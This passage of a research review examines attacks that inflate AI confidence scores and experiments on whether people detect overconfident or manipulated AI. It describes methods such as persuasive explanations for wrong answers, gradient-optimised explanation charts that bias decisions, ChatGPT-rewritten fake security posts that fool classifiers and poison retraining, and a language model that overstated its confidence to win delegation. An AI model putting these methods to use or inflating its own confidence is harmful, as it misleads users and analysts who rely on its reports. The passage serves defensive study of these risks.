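| Verifier model | A second, independently trained model | Attacks prepared against the first model alone | Becomes unreliable once the attacker can see its scores or gradients |
| Prompt-injection detectors | A threshold tested on realistic attacks | Hidden instructions with harmful wording | Passes harmless-sounding instructions with near-certainty |
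| Calibration audit with zero-knowledge proofs | A trusted reference set and a cooperating provider | Broad miscalibration, a swapped model, and scores changed after the model produced them | Misses groups and triggers that the reference set lacks, as well as altered inputs |
| Signed models | A trustworthy developer and a safe private key | Changes to the model file after signing | Accepts tampering that took place before signing |
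| Data provenance | Records of every source and change | Secret changes to recorded data | Accepts false or misleading data from a registered source |

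## Experiments on whether people notice false confidence

When automatic checks miss an inflated confidence score, only the user can catch it. Researchers have run experiments in which people work with an AI whose confidence is wrong. In some, they asked people whether they noticed the overconfidence. In others, they measured how much people relied on the AI, or whether people's trust recovered after they saw errors.

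### How far users rely on high scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated confidence scores, so their results show the habits an attacker could exploit. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Some saw the model's score before choosing. Everyone then learned the right answer.

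When participants couldn't see the model's confidence scores, they chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. When they could, they chose it significantly more often if the score was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. Relying on the scores was sensible because they were accurate, but if an attacker raised a wrong answer's score from 60% to 90%, the same habit would lead people to accept it.

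Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested confidence scores that were too high. They asked 1,224 online workers to predict whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some saw model confidence scores between 0.8 and 1, and others saw the same predictions with scores between 0.5 and 0.8. For half of the groups, the model was right in 11 of the first 20 cases, so the higher scores overstated its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

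In those groups, high scores made people rate the model's predictions as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The effect on behaviour was much weaker. When participants had first disagreed with the model, high scores made them only slightly more likely to switch to its prediction (d = 0.15), and the 95% interval included zero. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch only when their belief in the model passes a certain level. The effect on belief may also be partly an artefact, because participants reported their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale that the model used for its score.

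The same experiment tested the effect of an inflated performance estimate, the kind of false confidence that Sandia's label-flipping attack produces. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right in 60% of earlier cases and others that it had been right in 90%, and both groups saw identical predictions. When the model was right in only 11 of 20 cases, participants told 90% switched to its predictions 5.5 percentage points more often than those told 60%.

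After the first 20 cases, all participants learned how often the model had actually been right. From then on, a higher claimed accuracy made people follow the model more only if its observed accuracy was also high. An accurate summary of 20 results therefore removed most of the effect of a false claim about the model's overall accuracy. High scores on individual predictions still raised people's belief in those predictions (d = 0.56), but had no measurable effect on how often people followed them.

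### Whether users notice overconfidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people directly whether an AI was overconfident. In their first experiment, 126 people identified which of three US cities a photograph showed. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

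After ten photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, which is no better than guessing among three options. The 42 trusted it about as much as other participants trusted the well-calibrated AI.

Participants also relied more on the overconfident AI. Over the next 30 photographs, they adopted its advice at a rate of 69.6%, compared with 57.0% for the well-calibrated AI. The misuse rate, which measures how far people adopted wrong advice, was 41.3% compared with 28.2%. Using the overconfident AI still improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, less than the 11.9 points gained with the well-calibrated AI. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* had a similar result. Its 130 participants monitored an image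 classifier, and they performed better when the classifier's confidence was calibrated than when it was high regardless of accuracy.

The effect on behaviour was clearer in the photograph experiment than in the speed-dating one, possibly because the speed-dating participants also saw an accuracy figure for the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that a score has more influence when it is the only sign of performance that people see.

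Even a perfectly attentive participant could not have detected the overconfidence reliably, because participants had seen only ten answers and had not been told which were correct. By the formula for Wald's test, distinguishing an accuracy of 70% from a claimed 80% takes an average of about 94 answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

Users who have no labels to check an AI's answers against can still compare those answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance on a model depends partly on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel sure. An adversary could exploit this by leaving easy cases alone and inflating confidence scores only on hard ones, where users have no firm opinion to compare with the AI's.

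### What immediate feedback changes

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they find out straight away whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots and an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots. Participants decided whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

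| AI's confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher scores on wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's confidence score and v is how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, then

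$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its score. After each trial, both change in proportion to the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α set the size of each step. On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, though w varied widely between people. With these values, an attack that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.97 raises a person's belief that the answer is right from 71% to 95%. If both learning rates are 0.1 and the person then learns that the answer was wrong, their belief that the next answer with a score of 0.97 is right falls to 85%.

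Without feedback, people don't know g and cannot learn in this way. Many analysts get no feedback or get it late. An investigator may never learn whether a transaction that a fraud model cleared was honest, and it may take months to find out whether a forecast was right. A confidence gate further reduces feedback because nobody reviews the answers it accepts.

Participants in the experiment also had an unusually easy pattern to learn. The overconfident AI's scores were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Participants only had to learn to accept answers with scores above about 75% instead of 50%. If an attacker raises the scores of wrong answers until they match those of right ones, no threshold can separate the two, and the most people can learn from feedback is to ignore the scores.

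The reversed scores resemble those that Khanmohammadi and colleagues produced by attacking vision-language models. Of the participants who saw reversed scores, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants were mostly ignoring the scores.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) estimate how much even a perfectly rational user would lose when a language model inflates its confidence. They told a model its true chance of success on each task and rewarded it whenever a user delegated the task to it. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that the inflated reports eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% is due to information that the reports no longer contain, so no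 user could recover it by being more careful. The user is a mathematical model, so these results are not evidence about human behaviour.

### Whether trust recovers after errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a betting game that measured how people respond to confident errors. Participants judged whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. Each person saw 60 questions. Normally the AI answered 70% of questions correctly, including all those where its confidence score was above 55%. For one group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence scores between 70% and 100%.

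After those five errors, the group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal questions. Their judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Judgements right, up to question 40 | After question 40 | Mean bet, up to question 40 | After question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
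| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

After five or more errors, people's ability to judge the AI partly recovered, but their bets hardly did. The researchers treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. It may also reflect how sure people were of their own judgement, since they could bet that the AI was wrong.

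The loss of trust also spread to other types of question. In another experiment, the AI made confident errors on only one type, either trivia or mathematics. Participants bet less on both types, but the drop was smaller for the unaffected one.

Visible errors can therefore make users stop relying on a tool, which works against an adversary who needs them to keep using it. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI, makes the same argument. But an adversary who wants people to abandon a useful tool could plant a few confident errors where users will notice them.

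### Long explanations and persuasive wording

Analytics tools built on language models often explain their answers, and the explanation can affect trust as much as the confidence score does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the effect of that confidence depended substantially on how good the explanation was.

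Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose during the experiment. They would probably have done better by always following the AI, which the researchers had told them was historically right about 76% of the time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar finding that longer explanations increased people's confidence in an AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

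Explanations that show how much each feature contributed to a prediction may not help either. Zhang and colleagues showed nine participants such explanations instead of confidence scores. They relied on uncertain predictions about as much as on confident ones, although nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Experiments with deliberate manipulation

In these experiments, the researchers either simulated an AI with confidence scores they chose or used models that were naturally overconfident. None used scores that a real attack had inflated. Some other experiments deliberately manipulated people, but through explanations or conversation.

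Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, came closest to testing an attack meant to produce false confidence. They assumed an attacker who could not change the AI's answer but could rewrite the explanation that users read, perhaps through the software that passes text from the model to the screen. They had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and measured how much more people trusted ordinary explanations than adversarial ones.

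More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in correct answers. That alone does not prove that the persuasion worked, because people might have trusted the wrong answers anyway. The differences in trust between explanation styles are better evidence. The most effective explanations imitated an expert, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. Styles that did not suit the subject sharply reduced trust. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and on factual subjects such as medicine.

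In this study, participants' trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it and carried over little to the next task. Trust fell gradually when participants repeatedly spotted attacks, but recovered after a run of honest explanations. In the betting game, where participants lost money when they misjudged a confident wrong answer, the loss of trust lasted.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used optimisation instead of persuasive writing. Their attack has three steps:

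1. Record how people decide when they see a case, an AI's recommendation, and a chart of how much each feature contributed to it.
2. Train a small neural network to predict those decisions.
3. Use the network's gradients to find the chart most likely to produce the decision the attacker wants, while keeping the chart consistent with the AI's recommendation.

The attacker needs no access to the AI. Li and Yin tested the method on four tasks, including predictions of income and reoffending, and showed manipulated charts to 310 people. The charts made people's decisions significantly less fair by biasing them against particular groups, such as women in the income task. Participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the charts. The attack was meant to bias decisions, not to raise trust in the AI. Unlike this attack, attacks on image classifiers can inflate a score while leaving the heat map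 almost unchanged.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI. Agents with a hidden manipulative aim swayed people's choices, and agents with only that aim could be as effective as agents that also used established psychological strategies. The trial did not test confidence scores.

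Because experiments with real attacks on scores are lacking, it is hard to say how often an analyst would notice one. In most of the existing experiments, the miscalibration affected every answer, or several answers in a row. If an adversary tampered with one case in 100, a user who checked 50 cases would have about a 60% chance of seeing no tampered cases. The experiments may therefore overestimate how well people would detect a selective attack. But many participants were online workers doing short, low-stakes tasks, and trained analysts might do better if they suspected an adversary.

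### Warnings and other aids

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues tried to help people by telling them that an AI was overconfident. The 126 new participants read a description of the AI's calibration before practising on ten photographs. They learned the right answer after each one and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. They got no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

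This time, 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (74%) recognised that it was overconfident. But the researchers had told them this, so the figure mostly shows that people understood and believed the warning, not that they could detect overconfidence themselves.

The warning reduced the misuse rate from 41.3% to 31.6%, but it also raised the disuse rate, which measures how far people rejected correct advice, by 7 percentage points. People adopted the AI's advice 46.1% of the time with the warning, compared with 69.6% without it and 58.8% for people whose AI the researchers had correctly described as well calibrated. The AI improved people's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points with the warning and 7.2 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

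Participants lost trust in both the scores and the answers, though they should have lost trust only in the scores, because the AI was just as accurate as before. The warning's wording may have contributed. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. Stating the actual gap might have caused less overcorrection, but the experiment did not test this.

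Explaining the AI's accuracy more clearly may not be enough either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand an accuracy figure, but that this understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the AI more appropriately or make better decisions.

A more specific aid would show how often the AI has been right at each confidence level. Zhang and colleagues came close by presenting each score as a frequency, such as "correct 9 times out of 10" on similar people. This helped participants decide when to rely on the model, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. In an attack, such a display would help only if it drew on trusted cases of the kind the adversary had targeted, which is also true of an audit. If the software only converted the current score into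 a frequency, the frequency would be inflated whenever the score was.

Another common suggestion is to have users make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Participants in the income, speed-dating and photograph experiments all did this, so they cannot show how much it helps. The photograph experiment does show that it is not sufficient protection, since the overconfident AI still led people to adopt more wrong advice.

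A person's own answer is useful as a second opinion only if it tends to be right when the AI is wrong. In the income experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, but both struggled with the same cases. People did no better than the model when it was uncertain, so combining their judgement with the model's was no more accurate than using the model alone. The same problem would arise with a second AI that makes the same mistakes as the first.

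People's confidence in their first answer also strongly affects whether they accept AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each one-point increase in that confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Resisting the AI helps when the person is right, but many people overrate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

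## Evidence from deployed analytics and reported incidents

Incident databases, government advisories and news coverage from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to contain a confirmed case of an adversary tampering with an analytic to inflate its confidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, notes that attacks on AI in general also have relatively few documented operational incidents, despite an extensive academic literature.

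### What incident records contain

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. An incident must involve an alleged harm or near-harm, so it is recorded only if someone notices that something went wrong.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the database for incidents caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, and found none. The search does not cover the more than three years of reports since then.

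A cybersecurity company gave researchers data on real attacks against its deployed phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades.

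The phishing pages were real attempts to deceive people, but they lowered the detector's confidence. The sample could not have shown inflated confidence, because a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would never have reached the experts.

Accidental overconfidence is much easier to document than deliberate manipulation, as the rheumatology tests by Madrid-García and colleagues showed. A report that a deployed analytic was confidently wrong is therefore evidence of tampering only if investigators also find an altered input, label or model file.

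Other accounts are hypothetical. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) imagines an intelligence analyst who opens a tidy morning brief written by an AI agent. The agent has chosen which reports to include and how to present the uncertainty, and the analyst cannot see those choices. Graves is mainly concerned with agents that misuse their access rather than outsiders who tamper with scores, but her proposed remedy would help in both cases. Agencies would record which products each agent influenced, so they would know which judgements to reopen if the agent proved unreliable.

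### Fake posts in cyber-threat intelligence

Cyber-threat intelligence teams gather information about new attacks and software flaws, much of it from public posts. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work in which relevant tweets appeared up to 148 days before the official US vulnerability database listed the flaw. A team that reads only trusted sources avoids many fake posts but may miss some of these early warnings.

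A fake post can pass through such a system as follows:

1. The attacker publishes it on a social network, forum or blog.
2. Software collects it along with genuine posts.
3. A classifier decides whether it concerns cybersecurity and discards it if not.
4. An accepted post appears on a dashboard, where an analyst may confirm it as an alert.
5. The team acts on the alert, may share it with other organisations, and may add it to the data for retraining the classifier.

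Shafee and colleagues tested this route with 11,074 genuine security tweets. For each tweet, they identified the three words that most influenced a language model trained on security text. They had ChatGPT-4o keep those words and rewrite the rest so that the tweet no longer concerned security. A warning about "Remote Code Execution (RCE)" might become an announcement of "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE)". Three analysts removed the 1,340 least convincing results.

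The table shows the percentage of fakes that each classifier accepted as security-related. The specialised classifier is a neural network trained on tweets. The researchers revised their prompt to ChatGPT over five rounds.

| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, final prompt | Extracts from threat reports, final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87 | 97 | 97 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51 | 75 | 81 |
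| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51 | 68 | 74 |

The attack needed no gradients, and each fake took one query to a public language model. But the researchers kept revising the prompt until the specialised classifier misclassified more than 80% of the fakes. An outside attacker posting on a forum usually can't see a private classifier's output, and would have to test prompts on a substitute. That might work, since the two general models also misclassified fakes made with the same prompt.

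These percentages count wrong labels, not inflated scores. One further result does suggest that the scores were misleading too. The researchers mixed the genuine security tweets with 5,000 ordinary posts and 5,000 fakes, and measured how well the specialised classifier's score separated the genuine tweets from everything else. The AUROC was 0.523, which they describe as close to guessing. Because ordinary posts and fakes were equally numerous, this figure is the average of two others:

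$$0.523 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{ordinary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{fake}}$$

Here each *A* is the AUROC for genuine tweets against one of the two groups. If the classifier separated genuine tweets from ordinary posts with an AUROC of 0.95, which is plausible for a tool that normally has precision and recall above 90%, then *A* for the fakes was about 0.10. A fake would have outscored a genuine tweet about nine times in ten, and a stricter threshold would have removed the genuine tweets first. Alternatively, the classifier may also have done badly on the ordinary posts in this test.

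A second problem is that even a classifier that made no mistakes would accept false posts about security, because it checks only a post's topic, not whether the post is true. In another test, Shafee and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of every genuine tweet, and the classifier accepted 88% of the 110,740 results. These acceptances were correct, since the paraphrases did concern security. But an attacker could paraphrase a false claim in the same way, and an analyst who saw all ten versions might mistake them for independent reports.

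The researchers also simulated retraining the classifier on fakes that had passed both it and the analysts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 0.90 until they had added 4,500 fakes. After 9,402, the score was 0.57 and the classifier missed about half of the genuine security posts. Anyone with a trusted reference set should notice a drop that large, but an operator who relied on cross-validation might see a much smaller one, as in Kegelmeyer's experiment with clustered label flips.

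The study is weaker evidence about how people would judge fake texts. The analysts knew that the texts were fake, and the researchers asked them only whether the texts resembled security posts. The retraining test then used the same analysts' verdicts as its human check. Analysts who were screening incoming alerts as part of their work, and could look up a software flaw in a public database, would probably reject more of the fakes.

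Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed poisoning of threat-intelligence platforms is "rarely disclosed publicly". They describe criminals who announce data breaches that never happened, or sell old stolen data as new. News sites and intelligence feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone verifies them, which wastes defenders' time. In one case they cite, the car-rental company Europcar denied in January 2024 that it had lost data on 50 million users, and called the data fake. These deceptions reach analytics, but the criminals may only have wanted buyers or attention. None of the examples shows an intent to change an analytic's confidence.

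### Intelligence agencies and their analytic standards

Intelligence agencies are now using AI to help write judgements as well as to collect material for them. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that AI tools in the agency's analytics platforms would "help draft key judgments", check drafts against the agency's professional standards and flag trends. He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing it.

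US agencies already have rules for expressing uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. It separates two things that a single confidence score can blur:

- Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen. Analysts must use a fixed set of terms, each with a percentage range. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%.
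- Confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgement. An analyst may call it high or low, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood.

An adversary could inflate either the stated likelihood or the analyst's confidence. If an analyst turned a model's scores directly into words, an attack that raised a score from 0.62 to 0.97 would change "likely" to "almost certain". Ten paraphrases of one false claim could raise the analyst's confidence without changing the likelihood, because the directive lets confidence depend partly on the quantity of source material.

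The directive also gives analysts some protection by requiring them to explain the causes of their uncertainty, describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and consider alternative explanations. They can't justify "almost certain" just by citing a score of 0.97. The protection is weaker if the same AI tool writes the explanation and then checks it against the standards, as Ellis's plans might allow. The directive requires regular reviews of finished products, but does not explicitly require reviewers to compare stated likelihoods with how often the events occurred. Without that comparison, nobody would know whether "almost certain" judgements were right 97% of the time or 70%.

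A later directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the tools themselves. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, track its provenance, and test it for unexpected changes in performance. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, unless security prevents it. Staff remain responsible for the analysis and must be able to reject what the AI recommends. The performance tests could expose broad inflation of confidence scores if testers compare the scores with trusted outcomes, but a test of accuracy alone would not detect inflation that leaves the tool's answers unchanged.

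A separate ODNI standard on open sources is more relevant to fake posts. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it includes guidance for agencies on assessing a source's credibility and citing AI-generated reports, and calls for them to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Limiting sharing would help keep an unverified post from spreading to several agencies, whose reports could then seem to corroborate it.

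### Whether real attackers would use these methods

Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose whatever takes the least money and effort. They cite a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues also counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

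*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to software that detects intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders can't read the gradients of a deployed detector, and operators don't design such systems to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels.

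How far the objection applies to attacks on confidence depends on what access each one needs.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping clusters of training labels | Write access to the labels | None |
| Backdoor in a language model's confidence | A chance to fine-tune the model before the victim uses it | Standard training software computes them |
| ACE, black-box version | Control of the image, the target's answers, and a good idea of the true ones | From the attacker's own networks |
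| Black-box overconfidence attack on images | Control of the image, and repeated queries that return scores | None |
| Changing links in a graph | Control of some links, and the model's parameters | From the target |
| Reversing confidence in vision-language models | Control of the picture, and a copy of the model | From the target or its copy |
| Planted web comments | Permission to post, and knowledge of the task and its right answer | None |
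| Persuasive explanations for wrong answers | Control of the text that users read | None |

The objection is strongest against the attacks on graphs and on vision-language models, but an operator who runs a publicly available model has already given attackers access to its gradients. Other attacks can sometimes work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an adversary could follow the same search strategy but try random changes and keep the best. This would probably take more attempts, because gradients help locate useful changes.

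The black-box attack on image classifiers needs a score after every query, though it doesn't need gradients. Deployed systems often withhold that score. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which the first layers block attacks at scale and later layers mix machine learning with other methods. The system does not return its result instantly. An attacker facing such a system might never learn whether a change had raised the score.

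The remaining attacks are quite consistent with an adversary who avoids unnecessary effort and expense. Planting a false comment takes almost no effort or money, and an insider who can edit labels or a dashboard needs no knowledge of machine learning. A planted comment usually changes the answer and leaves the confidence too high, which is enough for an adversary who only wants a false conclusion accepted. Subtle attacks on single inputs that leave the answer unchanged are useful to fewer people, mainly those who know that an analytic already errs in their favour and need that error to pass a confidence gate.

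### What an absence of reports can show

Attacks on confidence could also be happening unreported. Attacks that leave the answer unchanged are hard to notice, and victims who discover tampering may not disclose it.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare if few of them would come to light. If each attack had a 1% chance of being noticed and published, 100 attacks would leave no public trace 37% of the time. With a 10% chance, that would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Nobody has measured the real chance, which surely varies by field. Banks eventually notice missing money, and victims of phishing complain. An intelligence judgement may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong, and an agency that found tampering would have reasons to classify the finding. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence about fraud and phishing than about intelligence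 work.

Poor detection is not evidence of attacks, since there would also be no reports if there were no attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own thesis. Near the end of their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Operators could reduce the uncertainty by checking pages that the phishing study could not cover. For example, the company that had experts review 9,000 uncertain samples could also have them review a random sample of the pages its detector had confidently passed.
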